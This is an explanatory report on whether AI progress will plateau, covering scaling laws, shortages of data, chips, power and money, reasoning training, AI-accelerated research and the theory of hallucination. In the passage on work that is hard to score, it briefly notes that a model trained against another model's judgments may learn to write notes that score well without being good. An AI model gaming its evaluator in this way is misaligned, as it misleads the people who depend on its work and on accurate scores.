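Chinchilla and Gopher show how much a small difference in loss can matter. With the original constants, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, a difference of roughly 2%. The corrected constants bring the difference closer to 1%. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

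*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides a longer record. It argues that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training better predictors. OpenAI measures the loss on its own unpublished code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which was good enough for the fluent conversation of the first ChatGPT, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). By the time the loss reached about 0.76, models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported. A fall of less than a quarter accompanied a large gain in ability. Better prediction doesn't explain all of that gain, because OpenAI also introduced reasoning training during the same period.

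Scores can jump suddenly while the loss falls smoothly because many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer and one wrong digit earns zero. If each digit is independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of a correct digit to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average loss per digit | Chance of a fully correct answer |
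|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 74% |

Between the first two rows, the model improves a great deal but its score stays near zero. The score then rises sharply while the loss changes less and less. The threshold is different on multiple-choice tests, where a model may assign steadily more probability to the correct option but gets no credit until that option becomes the most probable.

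A flat score can therefore hide progress, and a sudden rise doesn't prove that learning has sped up. Giving partial credit for each correct digit would make the improvement look gradual. This doesn't work for every test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites research in which some jumps remained whichever measure the researchers chose.

### Predicting task scores

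Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They found that only 18 tasks, or 39%, had scores that closely followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the others, scores sometimes got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small choices in measurement also affected the results. On a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two sets of training data looked better. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another that used fewer answer choices.

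Part of this disorder may come from the models tested. Scores on one reading test seemed to show no trend in a group of small models with similar losses, but Lourie and colleagues found one when they looked at models with a wider range of losses. They also acknowledge that better measurement methods could solve some of the problems.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) later found that models with equal loss had similar abilities, even when they differed in size or design, as long as they were trained on the same mix of data. The curve linking loss to scores still varied greatly between tasks, and lower loss didn't always bring higher scores. Developers often change the data mix between generations, so a curve from an older model may not apply to its successor.

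Performance on a task may be predictable even when it doesn't follow a simple curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. That is accurate enough to help developers plan, but an average can hide a large error on a task where scores suddenly rise. The network was also trained on openly available models, so its results are weaker evidence about abilities that no existing model has shown.

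### What the formula implies about a plateau

Under the formula, more computation always lowers the loss as long as α is positive. If a developer increased computation tenfold every two years, the reducible error would fall by the same 30–34% each time. If each tenfold increase took six years, each cut would take six years too. Shortages of data, power or money could slow progress in this way even if the formula still held.

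The floor could make further scaling pointless for prediction. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough computation the floor dominates the loss, so different ways of training become equally effective and the formula no longer helps developers choose between them. But the formula can't show how useful a model would be at that point.

Its constants also depend on how models are built. Chinchilla achieved a lower loss than Gopher with about the same computation because its developers divided that computation better, and improvements in data or design can have a similar effect. Such improvements seem to have continued into 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a markedly lower loss. It also quoted Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as writing that most of the Claude models released that year each used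 fewer than 10^26 operations in training, in many cases far fewer. People outside the company had tended to assume more.

Above all, the formula covers only pre-training. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki, that the loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists its index score as 137, compared with 149 for o3.

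Capability could keep rising for some time even if pre-training stopped improving. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly open-weight reasoning models improve when the perplexity of the underlying pre-trained model stays the same. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35–75% of that rate. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models, or whether methods other than pre-training could keep up that pace if pre-training stopped improving.

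## Could data, power, chips or money run out first?

A larger pre-training run needs more text, chips, electricity and money. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it grows tenfold roughly every 17 months. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations.

### Text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. They excluded text too poor to train on and allowed for the fact that training on the same text several times can help a model. They gave an 80% chance that developers would start using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey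 by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still relied on those dates.

New writing appears too slowly to help much. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in Semafor's April 2024 article *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that online data was growing by about 7% a year and training data by 200%. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A developer that started with 30 trillion and tripled the amount every year would reach 300 trillion in about two years.

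Forecasts of a data shortage have been wrong before. In 2022 Epoch AI expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock five times as large. Accounting for training on the same text more than once increased the estimate by another factor of two to five.

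The date when the text runs out also depends on how developers train their models. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if developers divide computation optimally between model size and text, the stock is enough for a training run of 5×10^28 operations, a hundred times Grok 4's. They expected a run of that size in 2028. But developers often train a smaller model on more text than that, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3-70B was "overtrained" in this sense by a factor of ten. Overtraining by a factor of five would use up the stock by 2027, and overtraining by a factor of a hundred would have used it up by 2025.

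Training runs smaller than Grok 4's need much less text. Doubling both the text and the model size quadruples the computation, so the text required grows only with the square root of the computation. By that rule, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 13 trillion tokens, or perhaps 40 trillion if the developer overtrains the model tenfold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Anthropic probably hadn't exhausted public text when it trained them, though the remaining text may be worse than what it had already used.

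Progress wouldn't stop as soon as the text ran out, because developers could keep making models larger while training them on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in ordinary scaling. The gains would eventually level off because, in the formula with separate terms for parameters and text, the parameter term keeps shrinking as the model grows but the text term stays the same.

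### Synthetic data and model collapse

The most obvious substitute for human-written text is synthetic data, meaning text that models write. Researchers worry that models trained on it will stop reflecting the patterns in human writing, a problem they call model collapse.

A toy model that only copies word frequencies shows how this can happen. Suppose a surname makes up one word in a thousand of the original text, and the model writes a thousand words. There is a 37% chance that the surname doesn't appear. If it doesn't, a second model trained only on those words will never produce it, and neither will any later one. Over many generations, rare words and facts drop out and the text becomes more uniform. But if each new model also trains on the original text, the surname stays in the training data.

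According to Stanford HAI's summary of experiments on real models, performance can collapse when synthetic data replaces real data, but developers can avoid this by training on both. Adding synthetic text doesn't necessarily improve the model, however. AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, according to one analysis Stanford HAI cites. This alone needn't cause a collapse, because developers still have their older archives, but they may find it harder to gather reliable human writing about recent events.

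So far, synthetic text has been better at saving computation than at replacing human writing. Mixing synthetic and human text can speed up pre-training five to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone. Training on synthetic text alone works for small models and narrow tasks such as writing code. Villalobos and colleagues found reliable gains only in fields like mathematics and coding, perhaps because a computer can filter out wrong answers there. Synthetic data is more useful after pre-training, including in reasoning training.

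Developers can also choose their data better. Stanford HAI's report cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has about a ninetieth of Grok 4's parameters but achieves "comparable" results on several benchmarks, largely because its developers carefully removed duplicates and poor text from its training data. "Comparable" seems generous, since in the report's chart Olmo 3 scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics contest and Grok 4 about 93%, which means the smaller model failed about three times as often.

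### Chips and electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training computation could keep growing fourfold a year. It considered power, chip production, data and the "latency wall", the point at which unavoidable delays in the computation prevent extra chips from shortening a training run. It concluded that runs of 2×10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that such runs would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, an increase similar to that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

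Grok 4's 2025 training run was consistent with that path, since fourfold annual growth from there would reach 2×10^29 in a little over four years. Later runs are harder to compare with the path because the leading developers disclose little about them.

The supply of AI chips is still growing, but more slowly than in 2023. By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a common unit, and the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, so an earthquake or a blockade could cut supply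 suddenly.

Chips need buildings to house them and electricity to run. AI data centres had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier and close to New York state's peak demand. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest single training run of 2030 will draw 4–16 GW, roughly a seventh to a half of the 2025 total. More efficient chips help, but not nearly enough. The best ones do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, an improvement of roughly 26% a year.

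The largest sites have grown quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it used construction plans to project the record to 2028:

| Date | Record site | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
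| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight, for Google DeepMind | 2 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The projected sites imply a pause of more than a year and then a jump. Between July 2026 and January 2028, the record would double about every ten months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* offers an explanation, which is that larger sites take longer to build, so developers have to commit money further ahead. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and a site ten times as large usually takes several years. The effect may be weaker than it looked in 2025, when the paper projected Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030, roughly two to three years later than Epoch AI's newer projection.

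Local opposition could add further delays. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Constantin reported.

### Money

The largest data centre of early 2026, New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected from existing trends that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, 9 GW of power and $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought developers would probably find the chips and the capital but was less sure about the power.

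Developers are still spending as if larger budgets were worthwhile. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the largest cloud companies' capital spending was about to exceed the cash their operations bring in.

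The leading developers can also take a larger share of existing capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But if their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, a quarter share would become the whole supply in about three years. They also need much of that capacity to serve customers. Training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third of AI's power, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. In May 2026, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

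### What would slower growth in computation do?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets from each operation. This gives:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training computation + growth of efficiency)

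The growth rates are logarithmic, and γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to added computation. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods barely vary with size. At that value, ten times the computation would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stayed the same.

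They also assumed that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to the computation spent on experiments. If all computation grows half as fast, both terms in the brackets halve, and so does the growth of the horizon. Counting researchers' labour as well as experiments reduces this drop only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend implied. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter at any given date, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. Slower growth in computing power would therefore delay dependable performance on long tasks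 more than occasional success at them.

The delays could be longer, because the fit showed some signs of levelling off for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% rose from two years to seven. A more pessimistic forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out, so as much progress as in the six years after ChatGPT could take another 20 to 25 years.

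Later measurements are evidence against a strict link between computation and the horizon. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's computation and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. The horizon now seems to double about every four months, which is eightfold a year. Their model implies that computation should also be growing about eightfold a year. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending is growing three- to fourfold a year, and chips probably aren't getting cheaper fast enough to double the computation each dollar buys every year. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, but efficiency may also have improved faster than the model allows. The model explicitly excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research enough to make up for a shortage of computation.

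### Getting more from the same computation

Algorithmic efficiency is the main offset to all of these shortages. A training method that reaches the same result with a third of the operations has the same effect as tripling the supply of chips and power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed for a given result halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year from the time horizon data, which also captures improvements made after pre-training, but their 95% range is very wide, from about twofold to 37-fold.

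*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher figure for 2023–2025, but catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because later developers know that a result is possible and can learn from existing models. The estimate also leaves out closed models whose training computation is unknown. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, but cheaper hardware and competition also lower prices, so this figure doesn't measure training efficiency.

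If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, efficiency accounts for about 44% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If training runs stopped getting larger but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by somewhat more than half. The main uncertainty is whether efficiency would keep improving at that rate. If new algorithms depend on ever larger experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a lasting shortage of computation would eventually slow efficiency gains too.

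Efficiency also helps reconcile two assessments from Stanford in 2026. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) described capabilities as advancing quickly, while the AI100 panel warned in November about scarce data and costly computation. That warning concerned the inputs to one method, ever larger training runs. The results described in the AI Index also depend on reasoning training and better algorithms. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reported that the panel even expected the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace continued.

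Estimates of the text stock support the panel's point about data more than developers' behaviour supports its point about cost. A company that quadruples its spending every year evidently doesn't think computation costs too much yet, although it could be wrong.

### Which limit would come first?

Developers will probably run out of good public text before they reach a firm limit on anything else, and may already have done so for some subjects. But text probably won't be the first shortage to slow the best models noticeably, because developers can reuse it, filter it better, train larger models on it and put more effort into reasoning training. A shortage of working data centres seems more likely to slow them first. Demand for computation already appears to be outgrowing supply, larger sites usually take longer to build, and nobody has a substitute for electricity. Growth will probably slow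 from about 2028 rather than stop.

This judgment is tentative because the evidence doesn't show whether chips or power would be the tighter limit, and most of the figures for all four inputs, including many in Stanford's AI Index, come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI is more optimistic. Its *AI in 2030* argues that growth in data, hardware, energy and investment can all continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not. Money doesn't look like the tightest limit now, but investors can withdraw it within months, long before a planned power station or chip factory is finished.

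## Can reasoning training and AI-assisted research keep progress going?

If larger training runs become harder to carry out from about 2028, developers will rely more on improving models after pre-training and on finding more efficient methods. Reasoning training needs little new human-written text. AI agents also now do part of the research that leads to better methods, and their contribution is the factor most likely to keep capabilities from levelling off.

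### Learning from checked answers

In a common version of reasoning training, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, often eight. The checking program, or verifier, scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then compares each score with the average for that problem. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The procedure makes the tokens in the right attempts slightly more probable and those in the wrong attempts slightly less probable.

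Developers can run this on huge numbers of problems because nobody has to write out the solutions. But if all eight attempts at a problem fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight will contain a right answer.

The gains have still been large. OpenAI's o1 is much more capable than GPT-4o, although the two predict text about equally well. Few public figures show how much computation such gains require. Hobbs and colleagues expected the computation used for reasoning training to grow at its early rate only until about 2026, when it would approach all the computation available for training. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total supply.

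### New abilities or more dependable ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this training teaches models to solve new problems. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate has risen from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

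They found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The original models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models solved. Training a small model on worked solutions from a stronger one did widen the range of problems it could solve, but that requires a stronger model to exist already.

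The reasoning training in these experiments made models more reliable but slightly less capable, if capability means what a model can do in at least some attempts. That would benefit users, but it would also make reasoning training less likely to replace pre-training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) challenged the finding because a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. When only attempts with sound reasoning counted, a trained model beat the original model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had read some of the reasoning themselves, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 very hard problems that the original model solved on a school mathematics test. They also found the narrowing in code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. So lucky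 guesses probably don't explain the whole effect.

The narrowing may be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traced it to problems whose correct solutions are too rare to appear reliably in the groups of attempts used for training. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems preserved the rare solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can push a model beyond its original range. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved but describes a rough consensus that training sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may add abilities near the limit of what it can do.

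The distinction matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It would produce the whole proof about once in a quadrillion attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts. The original model could already do each step half the time, but nobody could have obtained the proof by asking it repeatedly.

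### Paying for longer answers

Developers can also get better results by letting a model work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow and let them submit several answers to each task.

| Test | Kind of work | Increase in token budget | Average gain in score |
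|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

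Providers charge by the token, so solving roughly one more FrontierMath problem in every nine costs about ten times as much. That estimate is rough because the sample had only 12 problems and the models differed widely. The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by less than 40% and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. In medicine, using more than 600 times as many tokens produced almost no improvement, although a different setup might do better.

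Some of the return depended on having a way to check answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it wasn't. A lawyer asking about an obscure statute usually can't give the model that feedback. Even the lower figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right. In medicine, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

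Newer models generally made better use of large amounts of inference compute. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as compute increased, while later models' scores mostly kept rising. A developer can therefore get more from inference compute by improving the model, even if each model eventually gains less from additional compute.

### Work that is hard to score

The argument for a plateau starts from the difficulty of supplying rewards for some kinds of work. A computer can check an equation or run a set of tests millions of times at very little cost. But the results of reorganising a department take months to appear and depend on many other things, and the firm can't go back and try alternatives. Much office work falls in between. A manager can judge a briefing note, but only slowly. If another model does the judging, the model in training may learn to write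 notes that score well without being good. Models could therefore keep getting better at proofs and programs while improving little at management, much as in the OECD's narrow-tool variant.

There is little direct evidence on transfer between fields. Yue and colleagues tested models on problems from outside the training collection, but those were also mathematics problems. McFadyen and colleagues provide broader but indirect evidence by comparing three generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Newer models could solve more tasks in every field tested, including medicine. On the tasks that a model could solve at all, newer models also succeeded more consistently, except in medicine. This fits the argument about scarce rewards, but the generations also differed in pre-training, and the range of solvable tasks grew least on SWE-Bench Pro, even though automatic tests are available there.

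Progress on checkable tasks showed no sign of a plateau in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies two other central conjectures of analysis, as OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Proofs are an especially clear case of a checkable task because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. The local smoothing proof was in Lean one day after the models found it. A computer can't verify in the same way whether a conjecture is worth proving.

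ARC-AGI-3 requires more adaptation. It places a model in small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, where the model must act to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

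This task too can be checked automatically, because the program running the environment can record whether the player reached the goal. Developers can build similar games and train models on them. Still, the rise is good evidence that models can apply their skills in unfamiliar settings where success is easy to score. It is much weaker evidence that they can manage people or do the office work on which Epoch AI found that leading models still fell short.

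### AI that speeds up AI research

AI-assisted research could help with all of these limits by finding better ways to train models, score their work or use scarce computation. As of May 2026, the evidence for this was modest. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report, cited evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was incapable of research and development in key domains.

Six months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described the company's newer models very differently. METR staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times that rate wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees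 and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

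Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that progress across the public models alone could instead be read as one sudden jump with otherwise no change of pace. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) noted that many of the tasks had clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work. The estimate also doesn't show that reliability is improving twice as fast.

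OpenAI estimates that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, double the March figure. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. How easily people can check the work doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, since people can test code.

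AI research assistance is expensive. In mid-August, OpenAI found that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reported bills of up to $23,000 a day. Agents were then doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But very little of their output was high-level planning, and over half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed human intervention.

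### The slowest step

Research can't go much faster than the parts of it that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the mix of tasks stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the other 20% would limit the speed-up to five times. Kwa, a METR researcher, applied similar reasoning to coding. If half of the work isn't coding and nothing can substitute for it, faster coding can at most double output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Researchers can also do more of the work that AI speeds up, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, but this uses more computation.

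Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's estimate to work out how much faster researchers must be working. If larger training runs and better methods each account for half of all progress, doubling the total without faster growth in computation requires methods to improve three times as fast. Researchers need computation for experiments as well as time, and if the two matter equally, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range was four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because the easiest ideas are used up first. By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to accelerate at least 90% of researchers' former work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 25% success rate on serving code, unless that code is a small part of research or the companies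 differ greatly.

More computation for experiments could account for some of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, modelled progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Tripling progress then takes about 7.4 times the labour if computation stays fixed, but only three times if computation triples too. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing as AI made researchers more productive, and that allowing for this puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

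Such a bottleneck limits how much AI speeds up research but doesn't stop the research. At recent growth rates, better methods accounted for about 44% of combined progress. If training runs stopped growing and AI kept methods improving twice as fast as before, overall progress would continue at nearly 90% of its old rate. A capability plateau on checkable tasks therefore looks unlikely while AI keeps speeding up research this much. A shortage of data centres could still slow progress, because it would restrict experiments as well as training runs just as new ideas were becoming harder to find.

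## Must language models hallucinate, and are they doing it less?

Reasoning training and AI-assisted research don't help much with a fact such as a village councillor's birthday. A model that hasn't stored the date can abstain, search for it or make one up. Several theorists have proved that certain language models must sometimes make things up, but the proofs cover fewer models than their papers' titles suggest. In 2026 some developers sharply cut the share of false answers.

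### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered a model that learns under ideal conditions. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, meaning one that nobody could work out from a rule. Their example is a sentence about where and why Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday.

The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If you remove one document from the collection at random, the chance that no other document contains its fact is exactly the share of documents whose fact appears only once. A newly written document is in almost the same position as the removed one. So if 20% of the documents contain a fact that appears only once, about 20% of new documents will contain a fact that the collection lacks.

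Pre-training pushes a model to match the frequencies of real text. If a fifth of real statements of this kind are new, about a fifth of the model's statements must be new as well. But the model can't tell which new statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, since Wilkins ate one lunch and could have eaten thousands of others. Nearly all of that fifth will therefore be false:

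hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − (two small corrections)

One correction shrinks as the training set grows, and the other shrinks as the ratio of false possibilities to true ones grows. Miscalibration here means that the model produces certain statements more or less often than they occur in real text. A model that answered "I don't know" to every obscure question would be badly miscalibrated in this sense, though its stated confidence could be perfectly accurate.

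More training text wouldn't necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, roughly the same share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. But the bound is weak for facts that many documents repeat. A published article's title appears in reference lists, on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. They saw none for arithmetic errors either, because arithmetic follows rules.

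### Why generating is harder than judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that respond to questions and can abstain. They started from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements are valid, and half are errors chosen at random from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can be used to sort them. If there are a million possible errors, a statement is classified as "valid" whenever the model's probability of producing it is above one in a million.

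Suppose the model passes 10% of the errors as valid. That is 100,000 false statements, each with a probability above one in a million, so together they make up more than 10% of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects 10% of the valid text. A model that matches the frequencies of real text will then spend about 10% of its own output on statements it rates as this improbable, and nearly all of those are false because so few true ones exist. Together, the two kinds of mistake make about 20% of the output false, which is twice the 10% misclassification rate:

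error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid responses ÷ possible errors) − (miscalibration)

If the model sorts no better than a coin toss, the misclassification rate is 50% and the bound approaches 100%.

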